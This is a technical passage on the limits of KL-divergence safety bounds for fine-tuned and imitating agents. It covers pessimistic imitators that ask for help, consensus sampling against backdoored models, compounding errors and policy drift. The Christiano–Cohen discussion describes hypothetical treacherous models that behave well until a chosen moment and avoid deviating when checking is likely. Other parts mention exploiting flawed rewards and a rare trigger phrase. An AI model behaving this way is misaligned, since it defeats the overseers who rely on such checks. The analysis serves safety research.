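As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper ranks its models by current weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one across all actions, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

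Suppose a robot comes to an unlit traffic light for the first time, and three equally weighted models of its human driver remain plausible.

| | Drive on | Stop | Ask the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | – |
| Model B | 0.001 | 0.999 | – |
| Model C | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.067 | 0.933 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A policy that always drives on has a divergence of only 2.7 nats from the Bayesian average, so a modest limit on divergence permits it. Its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite, so any finite limit rules it out.

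The general guarantee has two parts. First, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true demonstrator model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never drops that model. Second, as long as the true model remains, the lowest probability for any action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own. The reference probability is the denominator inside the logarithm, so a smaller reference probability makes the KL larger:

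KL(new ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(new ‖ demonstrator)

Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrator, so the event bound now applies with the demonstrator's failure rate as p. If the demonstrator would never do something, no policy with a finite KL from the imitator will do it either. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

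The plausible models' predictions may differ so much that no ordinary policy is close to this reference. The optimiser must therefore be allowed to pick no action, in which case it should ask a person. Developers can assign zero utility to interrupted runs, so that the agent acts whenever its KL limit allows.

### The price of asking

An agent that asks at every step is safe but useless, so the proposal depends on requests becoming rare. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, has a finite expected total. The agent may keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, an asking probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

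The size of that total is less encouraging. With A possible actions and a prior weight w on the true model, the limit is

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Since α must be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. If there are two actions, the true model has a prior weight of one in a million, and the tolerated risk that the imitator drops that model is 1%, then α must be below 10^−8 and the limit is about 5 × 10^31, which is too large to be useful in practice.

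Their simulation went far better than this. An assistant at a travel agency chose restaurants for three clients, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The assistant considered about half a million models of the human agent, with α set to 10^−14. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Only three in eight steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit for this example is about 10^50. But the toy problem is very easy, because every observation of the human agent quickly eliminates wrong models.

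Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator together with the person it consults. This guarantee is much weaker than the transfer of the KL limit. Either the imitator or the person can take an action, so its probability can exceed the demonstrator's by a factor of up to one plus the probability of asking, and these factors multiply over time. In the two-action example, the bound falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−36 billion). The bound shows that the risk goes to zero as the demonstrator's risk does, but it is too loose to give a useful number.

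As soon as the design appeared, critics questioned how many requests the agent would have to make. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the forum post that introduced it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined N false models that each predict perfectly until a certain moment and then propose a catastrophic action. If that moment is different for every model, the agent needs about N requests to expose them all. Christiano thought it quite possible that an honest model would take 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, in which case some 2^100 treacherous models could have a higher prior weight than the honest one.

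Cohen replied that a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, so the honest model should usually be shorter. Cohen also argued that many treacherous models would depart from the truth at the same important moments, so a single request would expose them together. Christiano answered that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, and that a competent model would avoid departing from the truth when the agent was likely to ask. They disagreed about which programs are short, and neither had a way to measure that.

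Some reliance on a mentor seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either consult its mentor at a constant rate forever or face near-certain catastrophe. The rate can fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense and the agent can transfer knowledge between similar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to agents that also maximise reward. These agents mostly follow an ordinary learning algorithm and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

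Two further requirements are harder to meet. The imitator's set of models must include the true demonstrator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often infeasible when the demonstrator is a real person. Someone must also estimate the true model's prior weight to choose α. Staying close to people also limits how far an agent can surpass them, and Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

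### Do neural networks behave like the ideal imitator?

The theorem assumes that the imitator is uncertain in new situations, but neural networks can be overconfident in them. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks such as opening a door with a mechanical hand. For each state, the network predicted an average action and a variance. The variance was small near the expert's trajectories and collapsed almost to zero away from them, where the network had the least data to learn from. Training rewarded a good fit to the demonstrations and did nothing to keep the variance high elsewhere.

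If the reference policy is overconfident in unfamiliar states, a KL limit is very strict there, but it keeps the new policy close to what may be a bad guess. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². Moving the new policy's average action one unit away from the reference's gives a KL of 50 nats if σ is 0.1 and half a nat if σ is 1. Rudner and colleagues replaced the reference network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data, and their agents learned much better.

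This fix makes the reference more like the humble imitator in the theorem. The agent is then free to correct the reference's bad guesses, but equally free to exploit a flawed reward in states where nobody has checked the reference. Neither kind of reference preserves the expert's safety in unfamiliar states. The pessimistic imitator avoids the choice between them by stopping to ask when it is uncertain.

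Building one from neural networks is an open problem. The obvious approach is to train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives. In the 2021 discussion, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and more so as they get larger. They might therefore all make the same mistake, and without disagreement they would not trigger a request. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, was more hopeful and suggested varying the starting conditions or adding noise during training. Cohen and colleagues will not endorse such an ensemble where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant hypotheses.

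A later method avoids part of this problem by using models from different developers. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability of that reply under each model. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it abstains. The probability of a harmful reply is then at most R times the average probability of one from the s safest models, for any definition of harm.

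With s = 1 and a single attempt, the algorithm assigns each reply exactly the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, applied to whole replies and a fixed set of models. If one of those models is safe, the earlier proof also applies here, so a policy close to this reference is at least as close to the safe model.

In practice, even harmless language models often word their replies so differently that their output distributions barely overlap. If two models overlap by 1%, the method abstains 99% of the time after one attempt. Allowing a hundred attempts reduces this to 37% but permits up to a hundred times the safer model's risk. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models. *Towards Provably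 Secure Generative AI* (2025) finds that security falls sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that identifies models that are unsafe for a particular task and excludes them from the decision.

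## How small differences add up over an episode and over rounds of training

A fine-tuned policy that stays close to the reference policy at each step can still end up far from it over a whole episode, even if the reference policy is safe in every situation. By the chain rule, the KL divergence over an episode is the sum of the contributions from each step. Total variation distance also accumulates, and the proof shows why one early departure matters so much.

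### The coupling bound

Suppose we run both policies side by side from the same starting state, and the total variation distance between them is at most ε in every state. In any state, each action has one probability under the reference policy and another under the new one, and the smaller of the two is the part they share. Over all actions, the shared parts sum to 1 minus the total variation distance, which is at least 1 − ε. With that probability, we can draw one action from the shared parts and give it to both policies. Otherwise, we draw each policy's action separately from its leftover probability. Each policy still takes every action with its correct probability, and the two agree with probability at least 1 − ε.

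If the environment also uses the same random numbers in both runs, the policies stay in the same state for as long as they agree, and the argument applies again at the next step. They therefore agree on all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, which gives the coupling bound:

probability that the trajectories differ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

A failure can occur in one run and not the other only if the trajectories differ, so q ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)^T. When Tε is small, 1 − (1 − ε)^T is about Tε.

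*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) used this argument for a new policy that follows the old one at most steps and a different policy at the rest. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended it to any two policies.

### A mistake that cannot be undone

Suppose a software agent can, at any step, delete a database that has no backup. The reference policy does this once in a million steps and the new policy once in a thousand. At every step, the total variation distance between the two policies is 0.000999 and the KL divergence is 0.0059 nats.

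| Steps in the episode | Failure rate, reference | Failure rate, new policy | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 99.995% | 5.9 |

The total KL grows more slowly than the number of steps because the policies no longer differ once the database is deleted. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the new policy takes 632 steps on average before it deletes the database or the episode ends.

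Both bounds are nearly exact at 1,000 steps. The true failure rate is 63.2%, the coupling bound allows 63.3%, and the event bound allows 63.6% at a total KL of 3.7 nats. A long horizon therefore raises the KL that goes into the event bound but does not make the bound loose. With the per-step KL of 0.0059 nats in place of the total, the event bound would allow only 0.6%.

Now suppose that a backup restores the database before the next step, so the agent loses only one step of work per deletion. The distance between the two policies at each step is unchanged. Their trajectories still differ in about 63% of episodes, and the total KL is higher, at 5.9 nats, because the agent always continues to the end of the episode. But the new policy loses only about one step in 1,000, whereas without a backup it would spend an average of 368 steps with no database. This difference in harm comes entirely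 from the environment, so the distance between the policies doesn't reflect it.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford proved an identity that contains both the policies and the environment. For failures it takes a simple form. For each state, let V be the probability that the reference policy would fail if it took over from there. The advantage of an action is the amount by which taking it raises that probability, on average, if the reference policy handles every later step. (The name comes from settings where a higher value is better. Here a positive advantage is bad.) The lemma is then

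q − p = expected sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, over its own run

We can prove the lemma by following V along a run of the new policy. V starts at p and ends at 1 if the run failed or 0 if it did not, so its average final value is q. The total change in V is the sum of the changes at each step, and the average change at a step is the advantage of the action taken there. Kakade and Langford stated the lemma for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, but the same cancellation proves that version.

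In the database example, a deletion raises the failure probability from almost 0 to 1, so its advantage is close to 1. The new policy's chance of deleting the database is 0.000999 higher per step than the reference's, and its episodes last 632 steps on average, so its failure probability is 63 percentage points higher. If there is a backup and we count lost steps instead of failures, each deletion has an advantage of one lost step, and the new policy loses about one more step than the reference over 1,000 steps.

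The lemma shows that two policies may differ greatly in wording or style without any change in safety, because those differences have an advantage of zero. It averages the advantage over states that the new policy reaches, so a developer who has only the reference policy's runs will be averaging over the wrong states. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch".

### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

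Imitation learning suffers from exactly this mismatch, because the training data contain only the states that the expert visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors compound and that the bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. If an imitator chooses a different action from the expert's with average probability ε on the expert's own states, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

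imitator's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

One factor of T is the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps a mistake can affect. In the worst case, all the errors happen at the first step. If the average error rate over T steps is ε, the policy then has a probability of Tε of making an error at the first step, and if it does, all T steps may be bad. When ε is one in 10,000, an episode of 100 steps can have up to one bad step on average, and an episode of 1,000 steps can have up to 100.

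Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen that resembles text generation. A predictor produces a sequence one output at a time and has an error rate of ε as long as its previous output was correct. When it has to continue from its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 outputs, this comes to 284 mistakes, compared with one if somebody corrected every output before the next prediction.

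The bound on the extra cost can grow more slowly if the developer measures disagreement on the states the imitator itself visits. Suppose the imitator disagrees with the expert on those states with probability ε, and a wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. If a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again.

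Their algorithm, DAgger, collects this kind of data by letting the imitator act and asking the expert what it would have done in each state the imitator reached. It then retrains the imitator on all the data collected so far. The usual KL penalty in fine-tuning, KL(new ‖ ref), also averages over what the new policy does, so it avoids the mismatch, but only on the prompts used in training. When a failure counts once per episode, however long its effects last, u is at most 1, so the failure probability rises by at most Tε, as the coupling bound also implies.

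### When the horizon drops out and when it gets worse

Closeness over whole trajectories removes the explicit dependence on the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state,

expert's reward − imitator's reward ≤ 4R × H²

Here R is the largest total reward possible in an episode. H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of trajectories, which is the sum, over all trajectories, of the squared difference between the square roots of the trajectory's two probabilities.

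The proof bounds the probability that the two policies choose different actions at some point during an episode. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether we follow the expert's run or the imitator's. We can therefore replace one set of states with the other without adding a factor of T. The loss is at most R times this probability, which is at most 4H².

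The bound may still depend on the horizon through H². Suppose a reference agent never deletes the database and the new one does so on average once in a thousand steps. H² is 0.001 for an episode of one step and 0.79 for an episode of 1,000 steps, where the bound exceeds R and so gives no useful limit. Foster and colleagues' result does not depend on the horizon because they also bound H² by the amount of data. If one network chooses the actions at every step, as in a language model, and the candidate policies include the expert, ordinary training on n demonstrations reduces H² in proportion to 1/n, whatever the length of the episodes. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's loss did not grow with the horizon when they scaled rewards to keep the maximum the same. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

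The theorem for random experts is more relevant to a vetted language model, which chooses its words at random. Its bound has two main terms. The first is √(6σ² × H²), where σ² is at most the variance of the expert's total reward. If an episode earns 1 when it is safe and 0 when it fails, this variance is at most p, so the first term shrinks when failures are rare. The second term is H² times a logarithmic factor and does not contain p, so, as with Pinsker's inequality, the allowance for new failures barely depends on how rare the old ones were.

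Errors can grow much faster in robots and other systems with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* contrasts its exponential lower bounds with imitation of discrete tokens, where errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon. If a small steering error puts a vehicle one millimetre off course, and the vehicle's motion magnifies any deviation by 10% per step, that deviation becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. The coupling bound gives no protection because it requires the two policies to choose exactly the same action most of the time. Two deterministic controllers whose steering always differs, even slightly, have a total variation distance of 1 in every state.

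If the imitator is a simple policy, its errors can grow exponentially even when the expert and the system are both stable and smooth. When the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid this growth. But ordinary imitation avoids it if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and more complex kinds of policy may reduce it.

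### Bounds for long replies

Reinforcement-learning algorithms approximate the performance difference lemma. They have samples from the old policy, so they add up advantages over the states that the old policy visits to get a surrogate objective. Schulman and colleagues explain that this handles the new policy's first disagreement with the old one correctly but ignores how that disagreement affects later states. The error thus comes from runs with two or more disagreements, which is why it grows with ε².

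In the database example, the surrogate counts deletions of a database that is already gone. Over 1,000 steps, it predicts a rise of 99.8 percentage points in the failure rate, but the true rise is 63.1. Over 10,000 steps, it predicts a rise of 989 points, although a failure rate can't rise by more than 100.

In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated how large this error could be for a language model. They assumed replies of 4,096 tokens, a reward between 0 and 1, and a KL from the old policy to the new one of at most 0.0001 nats at every token.

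| Argument | Further assumptions | Bound on the surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 1,677 |
| New | None | 35 |
| New | KL of the whole reply is 0.01 nats | 8.2 |
| New | As above, with total variation of 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole reply | 4.1 |

The classical bound is T(T − 1) times the per-token KL. It assumes that the probability of having reached a different text grows in proportion to the number of tokens so far. The new argument applies Pinsker's inequality to the sum of the KL over those tokens, so this probability grows only with the square root of their number, and the whole bound grows as T^1.5.

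Although 4.1 is far below 1,677, it still exceeds the maximum reward of 1, so even the best of these bounds can't show that a typical update helps. Without further assumptions, the error bound falls to 1 only if the per-token KL is below about 0.000003 nats. The predicted gain would also have to be larger than the error bound.

These figures bound the surrogate's error, not the change in failure probability, which can never exceed 1. If the total variation distance between whole replies is 0.05, no event becomes more than 5 percentage points more or less likely, even though the surrogate's error may be as large as 4.1. With only the per-token cap, the KL of the whole reply is at most 0.41 nats, which in this direction of the KL allows a very rare failure to rise to about 34%. The bound of 1,677 is a reason to doubt an algorithm's prediction of how an update will affect its reward, but the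 relevant quantity for safety is still the distance between whole replies.

Li and colleagues propose excluding a reply from each update if any of its tokens has a KL above a threshold. Large differences can arise even without training, because separate programs generate the replies and compute the updates. In models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks are active, and a token's probability may jump from 0.001 to 0.9. In training runs on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method kept training stable at a threshold of 0.05 nats. This threshold is 500 times the value in their calculation, so the theorem does not account for the stability. The theorem also requires the cap to hold in every context the policies can reach, including contexts that appear in no sampled reply.

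### Why a small average can hide a large change

Nearly all practical limits apply to an average over sampled text, but the coupling bound as stated above needs a limit in every state. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average guarantees a limit in every state. For example, suppose one context occurs with probability r, the KL there is 1 nat, and the policies are identical everywhere else. The average KL is then r, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the maximum stays at 1.

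Suppose a certain phrase appears in one conversation in a million. After that phrase, the reference policy gives dangerous instructions one time in a million, and the new policy always gives them. The KL in that context is 13.8 nats, but it adds only 0.000014 nats to the average. As long as the phrase stays this rare, dangerous instructions appear in about one conversation in a million. The event bound uses the average KL and holds for this mix of conversations. But a user who discovers the phrase can type it every time, and the low average KL then provides no protection.

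The average total variation distance is therefore enough for a claim about the overall failure rate under the same distribution of prompts. The coupling argument also works with averages. At each token, the distance between the two policies' distributions of text so far grows by at most the average total variation distance at that token, so the sum of these averages bounds the distance for the whole reply. A claim about every prompt, or about what an attacker can cause, requires the maximum.

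In practice, reinforcement learning does concentrate its changes on a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. As the trained models solved competition problems, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed ln 2) between the old and new probabilities at each token. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the SimpleRL version, and at more than 83% for the DAPO version, which had no KL penalty and a looser clip. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

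The few tokens that changed accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. In the experiment, one model wrote a reply, but wherever the two models differed strongly, the token came from the other model.

| Model writing the reply | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens actually changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% (38 per reply) | 8% | More than 25% |
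| SimpleRL | Base | 5% (29 per reply) | 26% | Less than 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% (280 per reply) | 8% | More than 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% (173 per reply) | 45% | Less than 8.5% |

Most of the swapped tokens looked reasonable in context, and the trained models' preferred tokens were usually already among the base model's top three. A few such swaps were enough to change the course of the reasoning. The experiments tested mathematics, not safety, but they show that a model's performance can change a lot even when its average difference from the base model per token is small.

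They also don't rule out changes at the other tokens that matter for rare failures. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0003, far below the 0.01 threshold that *Sparse but Critical* uses for low-divergence tokens. Every step of the database example would count as low-divergence. The main measurements also left out each model's least likely tokens, as the models do when they generate text, although checks with the full distributions gave similar results.

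### Drift over many updates

Small differences accumulate over training as well as within an episode. Schulman and colleagues' Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) maximises the surrogate in each update while keeping the new policy within a fixed KL of the previous one. Their theorem requires limiting the maximum KL over all states, but they found this impractical because it imposes a constraint for every state, so the algorithm limits the average instead. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), its simpler successor, uses the clipping described earlier.

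Neither method limits the total distance from where training began. Recent work on language models keeps the same design. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from a bound relative to the policy that generated the samples, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the average KL to the previous policy. The underlying theorem guarantees that no update lowers the reward used in training, which may be flawed.

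How far many small updates can move a policy depends on their directions. Schulman and colleagues use the standard approximation that, for a small change in the network's weights, the KL is half the squared length of the change. Length is measured using the Fisher information matrix, which reflects how strongly each weight affects the policy. Under this approximation, the KL from the old policy to the new one equals the KL from the new one to the old. If 1,000 updates of equal size all point the same way, the total change is 1,000 times as long as one update, and the KL is a million times as large. If the updates are at right angles to one another, their squared lengths add, so the KL is only 1,000 times as large.

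The next table applies this to updates of 0.0001 nats per episode. It also shows the highest failure rate the event bound allows if the reference policy fails once in a million episodes.

| Updates | Total KL (nats) | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0001 | 0.004% |
| 1,000, at right angles | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1,000, slightly aligned (average cosine 0.01) | 1.1 | 10% |
| 1,000, fully aligned | 100 | 100% |

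The approximation becomes unreliable at distances as large as 100 nats, so the last row is only a rough estimate. But the third row shows that even a weak direction shared across rounds soon accounts for most of the total distance, and a reward that favours the same behaviour in every batch will tend to produce such a direction.

Many updates, each with a negligible KL, can together make a rare failure much more likely. Suppose a failure starts at one in a million episodes and each update makes it 1% more likely than before. After 1,000 updates, it happens in 2.1% of episodes. Each update need not move the policy by more than about a millionth of a nat, and the KLs of all the updates then add up to 0.0001 nats. But the KL between the final policy and the first one is 0.19 nats, about 1,800 times that sum. A developer who wants to know the distance from the vetted policy therefore has to measure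 it directly, because it can't be calculated from the KLs of the individual updates.

Kakade and Langford's own algorithm, conservative policy iteration, drifts in the same way. Each update keeps the current policy with weight 1 − α and gives weight α to a policy that looks better. With α at 1%, the original policy's weight falls to 37% after 100 updates and 0.7% after 500.

### Resetting the reference

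A KL penalty toward a fixed reference resists this drift because the penalty grows as the policy moves away. If the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, each replacement resets the penalty to zero. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and renormalises them. If that solution becomes the new reference and training repeats with the same reward, the factor applies again, so after K stages the total factor is exp(K × reward/β). Ten stages at β = 0.5 therefore give the same policy as one stage at β = 0.05.

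One stage at β = 0.5 raises the probability of the earlier exploit from one in a billion to only seven in a billion. The probability reaches 33% after ten stages and 96% after twelve, even though the penalty is equally strong at every stage.

Some algorithms move the reference at every iteration. In *Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021), the penalty is usually relative to the previous iteration's policy. Zhu and colleagues want to prevent updates that make a policy suddenly worse, which could be dangerous in a self-driving car. They have a good reason for moving the reference, which is that the final policy then depends on an average of all past estimates of each action's value, so random errors in those estimates tend to cancel. A flaw present in every estimate accumulates instead, like the exploit's reward. They also note that the KL term falls to zero once the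 policy is optimal. The penalty then no longer holds the policy near any earlier one.

Resetting is safer if the developer vets each new reference as carefully as the first. The event bound then starts again with the new reference's measured failure rate as p. This takes a lot of testing when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million episodes without a failure, and would have to repeat the test at every reset.

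## Systems that run indefinitely: mixing time and long-run failure rates

Some agents never finish an episode. An agent that manages a company's servers may run for years, and its total KL from the reference policy grows throughout. At 0.0059 nats per step, as in the database example, after about 2,300 steps the event bound no longer limits the probability of a failure that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy.

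For an agent that can recover from its mistakes, a more useful measure is the long-run share of time it spends in bad states. This share can stay small however long the agent runs. It depends on how often the agent enters bad states and how quickly it leaves them.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

A policy and an environment together determine the probability of moving from each state to each other state:

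P(next state | state) = sum over actions of policy(action | state) × environment(next state | state, action)

These probabilities form the transition matrix, which has one row for each current state. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, show how far a change of policy can alter it. The environment responds to each action in the same way under both policies, so if the total variation distance between the policies is at most ε in every state, each row of the matrix also changes by at most ε. A row may change by less because several actions can lead to the same next state. For example, if two commands both restart the same server, replacing one with the other changes the policy but not the matrix.

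### A two-state example

Suppose a server's firewall is either on, which is the good state, or off, which is the bad one. At each step the agent turns it off by mistake with probability "entry" if it is on, and turns it back on with probability "recovery" if it is off. In the long run the firewall must go off as often as it comes back on, so

(1 − bad share) × entry = bad share × recovery

and therefore

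bad share = entry / (entry + recovery)

The reference policy has an entry probability of 0.000001. Fine-tuning raises it by 0.001 and leaves recovery unchanged, so the distance between the policies is the same in every row of the table.

| Recovery per step | Average time off after a mistake | Bad share, reference | Bad share, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.001% | 1.0% |
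| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 50% |

With quick recovery, the firewall is off for one step in 500, which may be tolerable. With slow recovery, the same change in policy leaves the server unprotected half the time. Yet the bad share grows by a larger factor with quick recovery, about 1,000-fold (first row) compared with 500-fold (last row).

If recovery is impossible, the long-run share of time spent in the bad state is no longer a useful measure, because both policies eventually enter that state and stay there. The reference policy takes a million steps on average to reach it, and the fine-tuned policy takes about 1,000.

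### The standard perturbation bound

The same reasoning extends to any number of states. Let P and P′ be the transition matrices under the reference and fine-tuned policies, d and d′ their stationary distributions, and E the difference P′ − P. A stationary distribution does not change from one step to the next, so d = dP and d′ = d′P′ = d′P + d′E. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

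(d′ − d)(I − P) = d′E

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix I − P has no ordinary inverse, because each of its rows sums to zero. But the entries of d′ − d also sum to zero, and for such vectors a substitute called the group inverse, written D here, undoes the multiplication. The result is

d′ − d = d′ED

Kirkland, Neumann and Sze (2008), in *On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains*, trace this argument to a 1968 paper by Schweitzer.

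The formula is easier to interpret as a sum. If the reference chain settles into its stationary distribution from any start, then

d′ED = d′E + d′EP + d′EP² + …

The first term is the shift in state probabilities when the fine-tuned policy acts for one step in place of the reference. Each further factor of P runs the reference chain for one more step, and these steps gradually erase the shift. The long-run difference is the sum of what remains of every such shift.

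Each new shift has size at most ε. Suppose that after k steps, the distance between the reference chain's state distributions from any two starting states is at most Cρ^k, with ρ below 1. This is geometric mixing, and adding up the series gives

distance between d′ and d ≤ ε × C/(1 − ρ)

The multiplier of ε is a condition number. A chain that mixes slowly has ρ close to 1 and a large condition number.

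We can often reduce the multiplier, because a step of a Markov chain never increases the distance between two distributions. Each term is therefore at most ε, including the early terms where Cρ^k is above 1. With C at 1,000 and ρ at 0.99, capping those terms at ε reduces the multiplier from 100,000 to about 790.

*The Arsenal of Perturbation Bounds for Finite Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Mitrophanov, 2024) describes the same progress for systems that can change at any moment instead of in steps. An older method gives bounds that grow exponentially with time. A better bound grows linearly, like the coupling bound over a short episode, and holds for every chain. If the unperturbed chain approaches a unique stationary distribution at a known exponential rate, the bound stops growing.

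In the firewall example, each step multiplies the distance between two starting states by exactly 1 − entry − recovery, so the condition number is 1/(entry + recovery). *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) obtains the same value from the group inverse. When recovery has probability 0.5, the condition number is 2 and the bound on the rise in the bad share is 0.2 percentage points, which is almost exact. When recovery has probability 0.001, the condition number is 999 and the bound is 99.9 points, but the true rise is 49.9. This second bound is too high because it assumes a new shift at every step, whereas the fine-tuned policy spends half its time with the firewall already off.

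### Comparing condition numbers

Cho and Meyer compared eight condition numbers in a 2001 survey. Schweitzer's measures the overall size of the fundamental matrix, and Meyer's measures the overall size of a closely related matrix, the group inverse. Seneta's two measure how much the starting state matters. Cho and Meyer's own uses mean travel times between states. The next table applies five of them, and the geometric-mixing version, to the firewall with slow recovery.

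| Condition number | What it is based on | What the developer must know | Rise in bad share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer | Largest row sum of the fundamental matrix | The whole transition matrix | 200 points |
| Meyer | Largest row sum of the group inverse | The whole transition matrix | 200 points |
| Seneta, one-step | Least overlap between next-state distributions from any two states | Each state's next-state probabilities | 99.9 points |
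| Seneta, group inverse | Largest distance between two rows of the group inverse | The whole transition matrix | 99.9 points |
| Cho and Meyer | Mean time to reach a state, divided by its mean return time | Mean travel times between states | 99.9 points |
| Geometric mixing | C/(1 − ρ) | A proven rate of mixing | 99.9 points |

The row sums use absolute values. A rise of 200 percentage points is impossible, so the first two bounds give no information here, and the others give almost none.

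Kirkland and colleagues prove that Seneta's group-inverse number is the smallest possible multiplier for bounding the total variation distance between stationary distributions. A second number, equal to Cho and Meyer's, is the smallest possible multiplier for bounding the largest change in any single state's long-run share. Improving on either bound therefore requires more information about the change in policy. They also show that Seneta's number is at least (n − 1)/n for a chain with n states, so except in very small chains, this kind of bound cannot guarantee that the long-run change will be much smaller than the largest change per step.

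The condition number depends heavily on the layout of the environment, and Abbas and colleagues work out its values for a ring and a star. Suppose a robot patrols a ring of rooms and moves to each neighbouring room with probability 0.25 per step. Their formula implies that a per-state change of ε can alter a single room's share of time by at most 50ε in a ring of 100 rooms and 500ε in a ring of 1,000. If the rooms instead surround a central hub, and the robot returns to the hub from any of them with probability 0.5 per step, the limit is 2ε however many rooms there are. A disturbance takes longer to die away in a larger ring, whereas any two rooms in the star are at most two moves apart.

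A condition number also does not account for the direction of the change. If the robot starts going round the ring clockwise instead of anticlockwise, its policy is very different, but it still spends the same share of time in each room. Abbas and colleagues point out that condition-number bounds still allow for a change in these shares when there is none.

### Whose mixing time the bound uses

The formula d′ − d = d′ED combines the reference chain's mixing, through D, with the states that the fine-tuned policy visits, through d′. If we exchange the roles of the two policies, the same derivation gives

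d′ − d = dED′

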